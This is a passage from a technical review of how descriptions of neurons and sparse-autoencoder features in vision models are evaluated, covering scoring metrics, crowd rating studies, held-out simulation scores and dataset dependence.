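Correlation performs best overall, but the most informative result is that recall's score falls from 0.999 with 1,000 separate classes to 0.083 when the list of possible answers also includes broader labels such as "dog". That label has perfect recall for the neuron of every dog breed, so recall can't distinguish it from the correct answer. High accuracy on output neurons is therefore weak evidence that a metric is good unless the list includes descriptions that are too broad.

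Cosine similarity comes a close second, but a defect makes it hard to recommend. Adding 1 to every activation in one set of bird detectors cut its result from 0.90 to 0.04 in the paper's table (the text gives 0.99 and 0.01), even though this doesn't change which images activate a unit most. Every other metric gave the same result as before. Subtracting the averages removes the problem and turns cosine similarity into correlation.

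However, AUPRC did slightly better than correlation in the three settings where the labels came from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. This matters for hidden neurons because evaluators often have no human labels for the concepts they want to test.

For a set of bird detectors built on top of CLIP, correlation scored highest of any metric, but only 0.47. Those detectors recognised their own attributes with about 90% accuracy, so the score may be low partly because the supposedly correct descriptions didn't fit them very well.

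### Hidden neurons are harder

Training doesn't assign a concept to a hidden neuron, which may respond to several unrelated things or to a pattern that has no name. Raters judged CLIP-Dissect's descriptions a good match for about 65.5% of hidden neurons, even though the raters saw only the top images. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 95% accuracy on output neurons, but it suggests that success on the output layer doesn't fully carry over to hidden layers.

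A hidden neuron's function can also be missing from the list of possible labels. Classifiers trained on ImageNet are known to react to Chinese watermarks, which appear on some training pictures but have no class. When Bykov and colleagues applied INVERT to a hidden neuron in ResNet-18, it returned the label "African chameleon". They then added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the probe dataset, along with the two new labels, and INVERT returned "Chinese text" with an AUC of 0.99. This problem doesn't arise in most output-neuron tests, because the correct label is on the list from the start.

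Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too strongly on their ranking, since output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. They are more confident in the two checks, because the problem with rare concepts is mathematical and applies to any neuron. They also ran the checks on hidden neurons, but first had to decide which description of each was correct. They chose the one with the highest IoU, which gives IoU an advantage on those neurons.

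Researchers can also test describers on artificial neurons, which are small programs that take an image and return an activation according to a chosen rule. Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA this way. The advantage over an output layer is that the rule can be awkward. For example, a neuron could respond to grass only near animals, or to either dogs or trains, in which case "dog" is too narrow a description. Such neurons have short, correct descriptions, so a failure is due to the describer. But a describer that succeeds may still struggle with a real hidden neuron, which may not follow any rule that fits in a sentence.

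### A good metric on reused images

Oikarinen and colleagues advise using different data to write a description and to evaluate it, but neither of their checks tests whether an evaluator has done so. Both checks test only the scoring formula, and a sound formula still gives a misleading result on the wrong images.

Correlation can pass both checks even for a neuron with nothing to describe. Suppose a describer searches the same imaginary list of 20,000 concepts as before and picks the one that correlates best with such a neuron's activations. On 1,000 images, the chosen concept's correlation will be about 0.13 by chance. If the missing-labels test deletes half of the concept's labels, the correlation falls to about 0.09 on average, and doubling the labels at random has nearly the same effect. The metric therefore correctly ranks the chosen description above a narrower and a broader one, although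 all three are worthless. On new images, the chosen concept's average correlation would be zero. Using more images for the selection also helps here. With 50,000, the chosen concept's correlation reaches only about 0.02.

In most of the output-neuron experiments, the class names are fixed before anyone looks at the activations, so the concepts on the list aren't chosen by luck and the ranking of metrics is largely safe from this problem. The same protection doesn't apply to the hidden neurons in the two checks, because their "correct" labels came from a search for the highest IoU.

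A p-value for a neuron's label is too low if it ignores the search that chose the label. INVERT reports the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed between the neuron's responses to concept images and other images, if the neuron were unrelated to the concept. This p-value is valid for one concept chosen in advance, but INVERT can search 1,473 ImageNet concepts (1,000 classes and 473 broader categories). For a neuron unrelated to all of them, about 74 would reach the usual 5% significance level by chance, and the label with the highest AUC would very likely be among them. On new images, that label would have only a 5% chance of appearing significant.

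## What human raters judge when they see the top images

A hidden neuron has no class name to check a description against, so many papers that introduce a describer ask people to judge the descriptions instead. Raters usually see the images that activate the neuron most and say whether the description matches them. Every image they see activates the neuron, so the ratings can only measure something like recall. In the two largest studies of this kind, the describers had also used the images that the raters saw.

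### Rating one label at a time

Oikarinen and Weng ran two such studies on CLIP-Dissect. In the first, two evaluators rated the labels of 50 random neurons from each of five layers in two networks. They saw each neuron's ten most activating images and answered yes, maybe or no. "Yes" meant that the label described most of the ten images well. "Maybe" covered labels that fitted about half of them, and labels that were accurate but too generic.

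The average score was 0.655, counting yes as 1 and maybe as 0.5. The 65.5% figure for hidden neurons is this average, not the share of neurons with correct labels. The two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons, and one said yes and the other no for only 2.4%. Most of their disagreements were about what counts as "maybe".

The second study recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It covered 200 random neurons per layer, or all of them in layers with fewer than 200. Three people rated each neuron's label from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), again while looking at the neuron's top ten images. The table gives the average ratings, with the earliest layer on the left.

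| Network | conv1 | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 3.83 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.50 |

The overall average was 3.57, about halfway between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree". As a baseline, the team gave ten neurons per layer a random word from the list. Random words averaged 2.61, which the team attributes to noise in the crowdsourced answers. The average for CLIP-Dissect's labels was therefore about 40% of the way from the random-word average to the maximum score of 5.

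When CLIP-Dissect chose the word, it gave the most weight to the same ten images that raters saw. But the word also had to fit 90 other images, so luck probably explains only a small part of the 3.57 score.

### Choosing the best of four labels

Bai and colleagues asked raters to compare Describe-and-Dissect with three other description methods. Each rater saw a neuron's top ten images and four labels, one from each method, rated every label from 1 to 5, and then picked the best. The study covered four layers of ResNet-50, with 200 neurons per layer, and four layers of ResNet-18, with 50 neurons per layer. Three raters judged each neuron.

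| Method | Mean rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best | Mean rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

Raters chose Describe-and-Dissect's label more than twice as often as CLIP-Dissect's, the next best. CLIP-Dissect's ratings were close to those in its own crowd study, which suggests that such ratings are fairly repeatable.

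The team discarded about 27% of the 3,000 responses because the label the rater picked as best wasn't among those the same rater had scored highest. Someone clicking at random would pass this check 36% of the time. If random clicking caused all the discarded responses, it would also account for about a fifth of those the team kept. Those random responses would shrink the differences between the methods, so Describe-and-Dissect's lead is probably real for these images.

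It is less clear whether Describe-and-Dissect leads at describing neurons, because the choice of images didn't treat the four methods equally. The raters saw the top images from Describe-and-Dissect's ranking, and the images it captions come from the same ranking. CLIP-Dissect also ranks images by average activation, as Describe-and-Dissect does, so it had probably used most of them. The raters' images came from both Broden and ImageNet, but Network Dissection can only use Broden. For MILAN, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that images with the highest maximum activation would probably have been fairer. Network Dissection and MILAN, which received the lowest ratings, were thus the most likely to be judged on images they hadn't used. The order of the ratings could reflect this difference or the quality of the labels, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

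The raters judged whether each label described most of the top images. This question also closely resembles Describe-and-Dissect's prompt, which asks for a label that fits most of the captions. A method that summarises pictures well will score highly on this question, even if the neuron responds to only part of what the pictures share.

Extra detail can also raise a label's rating, even if the detail is wrong. With CIFAR-100 as the probe dataset, CLIP-Dissect labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "yellow", while Describe-and-Dissect labelled it "yellow-themed flora and patterns". If several of the top images show yellow flowers, a rater may well prefer the longer label. Checking the extra words would require testing the neuron on a picture of something yellow that is neither a plant nor a pattern.

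Ratings based on top images are also a poor test of the last step of Describe-and-Dissect, which generates images of each candidate label and checks how strongly they activate the neuron. In a smaller study of 200 neurons, labels chosen this way had an average rating of 3.97, against 3.84 for the first candidate. Raters couldn't see whether the generated images activated the neuron, so they couldn't rate a label higher for passing that check. The gain may instead come from more specific wording. For one neuron, the step replaced "Visual Elements" with "colorful festive settings".

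In another comparison, three versions of the selection rule received average ratings between 3.91 and 3.95. Bai and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to the choice of rule. The rules may instead differ in ways that don't show up in the top ten images.

### FALCON and the choice of neurons

The FALCON method raises two further problems for top-image ratings. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) describes how FALCON matches crops of a neuron's top images to captions from LAION-400M, a very large set of captioned pictures, and ranks the words in those captions. It then uses images that barely activate the neuron to remove words that don't belong.

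Suppose a neuron's top images all show dogs on grass, and many of the weakly activating images show grass without dogs. FALCON can use those weakly activating images to drop "grass" from the description. A rater who sees only the top images would accept "grass" as readily as "dog", so a top-image study doesn't measure this improvement.

The other problem is that FALCON labels only some neurons. *CoSy* explains that FALCON's original implementation covers only "explainable" neurons, which must have more than ten highly activating images. In ResNet-18, this restricted it to layers 2 to 4. An average rating over FALCON's labels would therefore leave out the neurons that failed the filter, which may be harder to describe. The crowd studies of CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect used randomly chosen neurons, so comparing their ratings directly with such an average would favor FALCON.

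Bai and colleagues left FALCON out of their crowd study. They compared their labels with FALCON's only by eye, on neurons from the FALCON paper's appendix.

### Agreement with human captions

MILAN's developers compared its descriptions with human captions for the same neurons, rather than asking people to rate them. The table shows the BERTScores from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* for four networks. For each network, MILAN had trained only on neurons from the other networks.

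| Network | MILAN and people | Network Dissection and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MILAN's captions agree with human captions more than human captions agree with one another. The comparison is loose, because scoring a caption against several others can give a higher result than scoring it against one. But a captioner might also do well because people describe the same pictures in different ways, and a caption near the middle of those descriptions is fairly close to all of them. MILAN's captions are shorter than the human ones, averaging 2.7 words against 4.5, and they use about 1,000 different words in total, compared with about 4,600 in the human captions.

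Bai and colleagues found an extreme case of this effect. They chose 103 neurons from ResNet-152 for which at least two of the three human captions were close in meaning, and compared the labels from several methods with the human captions. They also tried giving every neuron the same label, "depictions".

| Measure of closeness | Describe-and-Dissect | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | "depictions" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
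| CLIP text similarity | 0.777 | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.786 |
| MPNet text similarity | 0.109 | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.250 |
| BERTScore | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.854 |

(The BERTScores are much higher than in the previous table, apparently because the two teams scaled the measure differently.)

The constant label had the best average on all three measures, although it carries no information about any neuron. The order of the real methods also reverses between the first two rows. Bai and colleagues conclude that these captions are too noisy to use as the correct answers when comparing methods. That seems right for small differences. MILAN's lead over Network Dissection in the previous table is larger, but part of it may come from MILAN having learned the crowd workers' writing style.

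The main problem is that MILAN and the workers describe the same 15 top images. Even if the captions were cleaner and the two agreed perfectly, that would not show how the neuron responds to other images.

People and describers can also make the same mistake. CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron in the first layer of ResNet-152 "underwater", and the human annotators made a similar choice. Oikarinen and Weng think the neuron probably detects something closer to blue. "Underwater" would still count as a success if it were compared with the human captions. A photograph of a blue car would be a better test, since it should activate a neuron for blue but not one for underwater scenes.

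Comparing a captioner's output with human captions can still reveal its worst errors. MILAN's caption for one neuron was "noodle dishes", while a person's was "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". For another neuron, its caption was "athletes", although the highlighted regions showed the crowd.

Some papers make this comparison without any score. In *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023) asked five people to describe top-activating image patches, the same kind their method labels with CLIP. They report high agreement and support it with examples. They got more informative evidence by switching neurons off. When they removed a neuron labelled "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado", the network's accuracy on the class "guacamole" fell by 84%. This supports the label without anyone having to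 look at the patches again, though it shows what the neuron is used for, not everything that activates it.

### Predicting which unseen image activates the neuron

Other studies give people a task with a right answer. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed participants reference images for a unit, then asked which of two new images activated it more strongly. Participants were right 92% of the time when the references were natural photographs, and 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. Guessing would give 50%. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images.

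This design fixes two weaknesses of the rating studies. The two query images are new, so participants can't succeed by describing the reference images. The network's activations determine the correct answer, so being lenient doesn't improve a participant's score.

However, the task is easy, because one query image activates the unit very strongly and the other very weakly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tried less extreme query images in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a study of 767 units in nine networks with more than 130,000 responses, and accuracy dropped sharply. Knowing what the strongest images look like helped people much less with the images in between. A text description written from the strongest images may well have the same weakness.

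Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set participants a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered one of two patches of a photograph and asked participants which cover would change the unit's activation more. Participants who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. With references, accuracy rose only to between 66% and 68%, depending on the type of reference. So people can often recognise an image that will activate a unit without knowing which part of it matters. Comparing these scores only with chance would overstate how much the references helped, because participants beat chance with no information about the unit.

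*Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the original task. It replaced the participant with a model that judges how similar two images look and chooses the query image that best matches the references. The resulting scores correlated well with human accuracy, and a new experiment with human participants supported them. Automation let the team score more than 70 million units from 835 networks, far too many to test with human participants.

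None of these experiments tests a text description. The 92% measures how well people generalise from example images, not the accuracy of any label. A participant might spot the right image by a texture that nobody has a word for, and a describer can write the wrong label for a unit even when its images make its preference obvious.

One could adapt the task to text by replacing the reference images with a description. If the query images were a random active image and a random inactive one, accuracy would estimate the reversed AUC. This would be a held-out test, although the description "animal" could still score well for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

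### What top-image ratings are good for

Top-image ratings are cheap. Oikarinen and Weng paid five cents per rating, so three ratings for each of up to 2,000 neurons cost at most $300. Bai and colleagues paid eight cents per response, or $240 for 3,000. Raters need no training or access to the network, and the method works for any describer, including those that write free-form text.

Raters also detect labels that are plainly wrong. If a neuron's ten strongest images all show buses and the label is "music", they can reject it without a stricter test. Raters scored CLIP-Dissect's labels at 3.57 and random words at 2.61, so on average they notice such mismatches, even if individual answers are noisy.

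A low rating doesn't always mean the describer failed. Oikarinen and Weng point out that many poorly rated neurons may have no simple description. Raters would also reject a correct label when the probe dataset lacks the concept, as with the heron neurons.

A high rating is harder to interpret, because a label that fits the top images may not fit images with lower activations. Oikarinen and Weng looked beyond the top ten images by sampling from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for some of the neurons they considered most interpretable. The labels tended to match the top 0.1% well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to them. Labels for simple properties such as colours fit these images better than labels for objects.

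Part of this decline is unavoidable. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images of each class, which is 0.1% of the total, so even for a perfect detector of one class, the rest of the top 1% must be images of other classes. How strongly the neuron responds to those other images matters more, but a yes-or-no judgement of the top ten doesn't record it.

Researchers could easily avoid reusing images by splitting the probe dataset at random and withholding the same half from every describer in the comparison. This would require no extra ratings, but descriptions that are too broad would still pass as easily as before.

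## Scoring descriptions on other natural images

Ratings based on a neuron's top images usually reuse the describer's images and leave out weaker activations. Evaluators can avoid both problems by scoring descriptions on new photographs that cover the neuron's whole range of activations. These photographs can come from the same collection as the describer's images or from a different one.

### How much of a neuron's effect the top images carry

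Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much a neuron's top images matter to the network. They set the activation of one ResNet-50 neuron at a time to 0 and ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through the altered network. For each image, they recorded whether the prediction switched between right and wrong, and how much the loss changed. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. They expressed both changes as a share of the network's total over all images and combined them:

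impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

Each change is the value with the neuron minus the value without it, so the impact is positive when the neuron helps. The top images' share is the sum of the absolute impacts on those images divided by the sum over all images. The table gives the average share for neurons in the first layer, the last group of layers and the whole network.

| Images included | First layer | Layer 4 | All layers |
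|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 15 images that MILAN uses account for about 0.26% of a neuron's effect, and the 100 that CLIP-Dissect uses account for about 1.5%. A top-15 image has nearly nine times the effect of an average image, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the total.

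The exact shares depend on how one switches a neuron off. Some neurons are never close to 0, so setting them to 0 also removes a constant amount that later layers may depend on. This disturbs the network even on images where the neuron's activation is ordinary. Replacing the activation with its average would avoid this and probably give the top images a larger share for such neurons, but it seems unlikely to turn 0.26% into most of the effect.

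Despite this measurement, a description of the top images is still useful for knowing what a neuron responds to most strongly, but understanding what the neuron does in the network also requires considering the other 99.97% of images.

### Descriptions with several weighted concepts

Oikarinen and Weng's own describer, **Linear Explanations**, tries to cover the whole range. Its descriptions are weighted sums of concepts. For one ResNet-50 neuron, the description is

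2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47

An image that certainly shows a crab and no wind instrument should therefore have an activation of about 2.92, and an image with neither should have about 0.47. CLIP-Dissect labels this neuron "lobster", and MILAN labels it "human hands".

The method first splits the probe dataset at random into 70% training images, 10% validation images and 20% test images. For ImageNet, that means 35,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images. It then works in three steps:

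1. For every image and every concept on a list, estimate the probability that the image shows the concept. One version takes this from the dataset's labels. The other uses SigLIP, which allows a longer list of 8,438 concepts.
2. On the training images, fit a linear regression that predicts the neuron's activation from these probabilities. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero.
3. Starting from nothing, repeatedly try the ten concepts with the highest weights and add the best one. Stop at ten concepts, or when no addition raises the correlation on the validation images by more than 0.02.

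None of this uses the test images. The SigLIP version ends up with an average of 4.7 concepts for the late ResNet-50 neurons.

Some neurons need descriptions with more than one concept because they respond to different things at different strengths. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. The older describers mention only the snow.

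### Simulating a neuron with SigLIP

Oikarinen and Weng score descriptions on the test images by simulation. Researchers had already automated this for language models by having GPT-4 predict a neuron's activations on a few new text excerpts. Oikarinen and Weng apply the method to vision, using a larger SigLIP model than the one their describer uses.

SigLIP suits the task better than the original CLIP because its training treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question, whereas CLIP's training splits probability among the texts. A picture of a dog on a sofa should get a high probability for both "dog" and "sofa", which is hard when raising one lowers the other.

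SigLIP turns the image x and the concept c into vectors and takes their dot product, sim(x, c). The simulator converts this similarity into a probability:

P(c | x) = σ(a · (sim(x, c) + b))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng chose the constants a and b so that the probabilities match ImageNet's labels, including broader categories from WordNet, as closely as possible. They calibrated on ImageNet validation images, possibly including some from the test set. Any overlap is unlikely to matter, because the calibration fits only two numbers and doesn't use the neuron's activations.

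The simulated activation is the weighted sum of the probabilities, s(x) = Σ wᵢ P(cᵢ | x). For an ordinary label, it is just the probability of that one concept. The score is the correlation between simulated and real activations over the n test images:

ρ = (1/n) Σ ŝ(x) · â(x)

The hats mean that each list has been shifted and scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is the correlation score, which passed both label checks, computed with SigLIP's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

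SigLIP has to process each image only once, and scoring another description then takes very little computation. Oikarinen and Weng could therefore use all 10,000 test images for every neuron.

### Scores on the held-out fifth

The table gives the average correlation for neurons in the second-to-last layer of five networks. The last two networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches together. Network Dissection and MILAN need a map of activations, so they have no scores for the last three networks.

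| Network | MILAN | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations (labels) | Linear Explanations (SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | – | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

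Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in activation that a prediction accounts for. A description with a correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation. CLIP-Dissect's average correlation of 0.19 corresponds to under 4%, and MILAN's 0.09 corresponds to under 1%.

A low correlation can mean that a label is wrong, or that it correctly describes the neuron's strongest responses but not the rest, so these numbers do not mean that the labels are mostly wrong. Suppose a neuron detects one ImageNet class that makes up one image in 1,000, and its average activation on that class is ten standard deviations higher than on everything else. Even with a perfect simulator, the correct label has a correlation of only 0.30, because nearly all the remaining variation is among images of other classes.

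Overfitting probably explains little of the shortfall in the Linear Explanations scores. With 35,000 training images, the best of 8,438 unrelated concepts would reach a correlation of only about 0.02 by chance, and the best five together about 0.04. *Linear Explanations* doesn't specify which images produced the labels for the older methods. If some of them were test images, the overlap could only have raised the older methods' scores, so it can't explain why those scores were lower.

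The comparison favours Linear Explanations in other ways. It fits the whole range of activations, whereas the older methods weren't built to predict weak ones. It also adds concepts according to their effect on correlation, which is the score used to evaluate it. Finally, it can use several concepts per neuron, while the older methods use one label. The extra concepts don't fully explain its lead, because its SigLIP descriptions for ViT-B/16 average only 1.8 concepts and still score twice as high as CLIP-Dissect's labels.

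Held-out correlation also leads to different conclusions about early layers than top-image ratings do. The table compares the two measures for CLIP-Dissect's labels in ResNet-50, using ratings from the Mechanical Turk study.

| | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.50 |
| Average held-out correlation | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

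Raters found the labels about equally good in all four groups of layers, but the correlation in the first two groups is roughly a third of that in the last. Oikarinen and Weng give two reasons for the low scores in early layers. The neurons may be harder to describe, and the simulator uses whole images, while an early neuron often responds to small patches. The second is a flaw in the test, and the scores don't show how much of the drop it causes.

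The simulator can also score individual descriptions incorrectly. For example, the labels version of Linear Explanations can correctly use "leporid", a broader ImageNet category for the family of rabbits and hares, and still score badly if SigLIP can't match the word to images of these animals. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the simulator with an original CLIP model, all the scores fell, but the order of the methods stayed the same. The SigLIP version of their own method fell the most, from 0.38 to 0.30, so it had gained some advantage from a related simulator.

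### Putting the prediction into the network

Correlation treats all variation in a neuron's activation alike, whether or not the rest of the network makes use of it. Oikarinen and Weng therefore also tried **ablation scoring**, in which they replaced the neuron's real activation with the simulated one and checked how much the network's loss changed:

score = 1 − Σ |loss with simulated activation − normal loss| / Σ |loss with average activation − normal loss|

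A perfect simulation scores 1, and always predicting the neuron's average activation scores 0. Unlike correlation, this score requires the simulated values to be on the right scale, so the team fitted a multiplier and an offset on the validation images before scoring on the test images.

For the last group of layers in ResNet-50, MILAN scored 0.014, Network Dissection 0.017 and CLIP-Dissect 0.022. Linear Explanations scored 0.043 with labels and 0.073 with SigLIP. So even the best descriptions removed only about 7% of the disturbance caused by fixing a neuron at its average.

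The ablation score ranks the methods in the same order as correlation does, and across individual descriptions it rises roughly with the square of the correlation. The two scores therefore rank descriptions largely the same way, and correlation takes much less computation. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the remaining error comes from neurons with no simple description.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

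If neurons are the wrong units to describe, researchers can describe the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features. It has many more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing. Each feature has a value for each image or image patch, so evaluators can test its description the same way as a neuron's.

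*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses SigLIP simulation on held-out photographs for both ResNet neurons and autoencoder features of CLIP models. Like FALCON, its describer uses weakly activating images. It pairs each top image with the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below average, and removes what the two share before choosing a label.

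Bouanani and colleagues' simulation score is a correlation, like the one in *Linear Explanations*, but the two are not directly comparable. Bouanani and colleagues apply the logistic function directly to the similarity, without the calibrating constants. For similarities from −0.1 to 0.2, the function is almost a straight line, with values from 0.475 to 0.550. Their score is therefore close to a correlation with the raw similarity, so small differences among the many images that don't show the concept also affect it. Calibration can reduce this effect by pushing the probabilities for nearly all of those images towards zero.

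Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, used a different task, similar to the one in which people had to pick the more activating of two new images. They trained autoencoders on two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, for each of four datasets (two of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet). For each combination of model and dataset, they removed features that were almost never active, active too often, or active mainly on backgrounds, then picked 1,000 of the rest at random. The language model GPT-5.6-Terra wrote a one-sentence description of each feature from its top training images. The same model was then given the description and two held-out images, and had to pick the image that activated the feature more.

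The team chose pairs of images that look alike. The two images had to be more similar than 99% of random pairs, and the weaker activation had to be less than 15% of the stronger one. A vague description such as "a bird" doesn't help when both images show similar birds. The table gives the accuracy for DINOv3 features, where guessing would give 50%. In the last two columns, the model received example images instead of a description.

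| Dataset | Description | Top images | Top and weakly activating images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds | 62.8% | 66.3% | 73.0% |
| CUB (birds) | 59.0% | 64.3% | 70.3% |
| Cars | 61.5% | 67.4% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet | 74.1% | 74.7% | 76.9% |

The descriptions did about as well for SigLIP 2, with accuracies from 59.1% to 71.1%. If the model picks at random whenever it can't determine the answer, an accuracy of 62.8% means it determined the answer for about a quarter of the pairs. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features, but on birds and cars they miss most of what distinguishes two similar images.

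Part of the loss comes from the choice of exemplars. In a smaller run with 200 NABirds features, descriptions written from top images alone gave an accuracy of 62.9% on held-out images. When the model also saw weakly activating images before writing, accuracy rose to 67.3%. Scores that compare a description with the highly activating regions barely changed. CLIP similarity went from 0.204 to 0.202 and overlap from 0.240 to 0.248, so an evaluator who relied on these scores would have missed the improvement. Gu and colleagues suspect that the models behind the scores don't recognise such fine details.

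These accuracies don't show whether autoencoder features are easier or harder to describe than neurons, because Gu and colleagues didn't test neurons on the same pairs. GPT-5.6-Terra both wrote and used the descriptions, so they might be more or less helpful to a person than to the model.

### One neuron, two collections

All the tests so far draw the new images from the same collection as the old ones. Yan and colleagues' guarantee has the same restriction, since it assumes all images are drawn independently from one population.

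Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, changing only the image dataset. One run used ADE20k and the other used Pascal, both of which are parts of Broden. In the last layer before the output, 123 neurons received an acceptable label (IoU above 0.04) from each dataset. The main text counts 60 of these neurons with very different labels on the two datasets, and the appendix counts 69. One neuron, for example, was labeled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal.

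Some labels would disagree even if the image collection stayed the same. When Yan and colleagues resampled a single dataset, Network Dissection gave a ResNet-50 neuron its most common label in 79.2% of runs on average. At that rate, two runs would give different labels to at most about 37% of neurons. Many of those pairs would be near-synonyms, which Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't count as disagreements, so the change of collection probably accounts for much of the disagreement they found.

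The two datasets differ greatly. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Neither dataset closely matches the network's training data. Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the network's final layer on each dataset to reproduce the original scene predictions, and the retrained network matched them for 75.7% of images on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the training data.

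No published study seems to have written descriptions on ImageNet and scored them on Places365, or the other way round. The closest evidence is an appendix table by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which gives scores for both labels of the 69 neurons on both datasets. Only five of the 69 ADE20k labels pass the 0.04 threshold on Pascal, and only two of the Pascal labels pass it on ADE20k. Labels in general would transfer better than this, because the table covers neurons whose labels had already disagreed.

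A describer's labels can also depend on the image collection used in its training. Oikarinen and Weng compared two versions of MILAN on a network trained on Places365. The version that learned only from ImageNet networks gave vaguer labels for some neurons, such as "vehicles" for a neuron that responds to buses.

### The same effect in a language model

The best-known case of this problem involves BERT, a language model from Google. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 had a different pattern in each text collection. Those from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs; those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date; and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a bag. Each collection alone would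 have led a researcher to a different, confident description of the neuron.

Two annotators looked for patterns in the top ten sentences of 25 random neurons, taken from one of four collections at a time. Both found a pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for sets of ten random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Both annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons, so a clear theme among a neuron's top examples is not evidence that the neuron is special.

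Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources:

- **Separate collections.** Each collection covers a narrow range of possible sentences, and a simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which collection a sentence came from.
- **Neighbouring sentences.** BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences at the far end of any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, even if the direction as a whole has no meaning.
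- **Annotators.** People see patterns that may not be there, and some of the annotators found them far more often than others.

The first source overlaps with the restriction to top activations. For a given neuron and two collections, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other cases, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other. A label based on the weaker collection's top examples then describes the neuron's middling responses.

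Some meaning survived a change of collection. The team checked whether the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. It did for 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs in a single collection, but for only 1.9% of pairs in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

The illusion may be weaker for the neurons in most vision studies. BERT's neurons in this experiment are coordinates of the model's main running representation, and there is little reason for a single coordinate to mean more than a random mixture. Channels in a convolutional network pass through a step that acts on each one separately, so there is more reason for a single channel to be meaningful. *Linear Explanations* reports a difference of this kind in the last block of one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, where CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average correlation of 0.17 for neurons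 that go through such a step and 0.03 for coordinates of the main representation.

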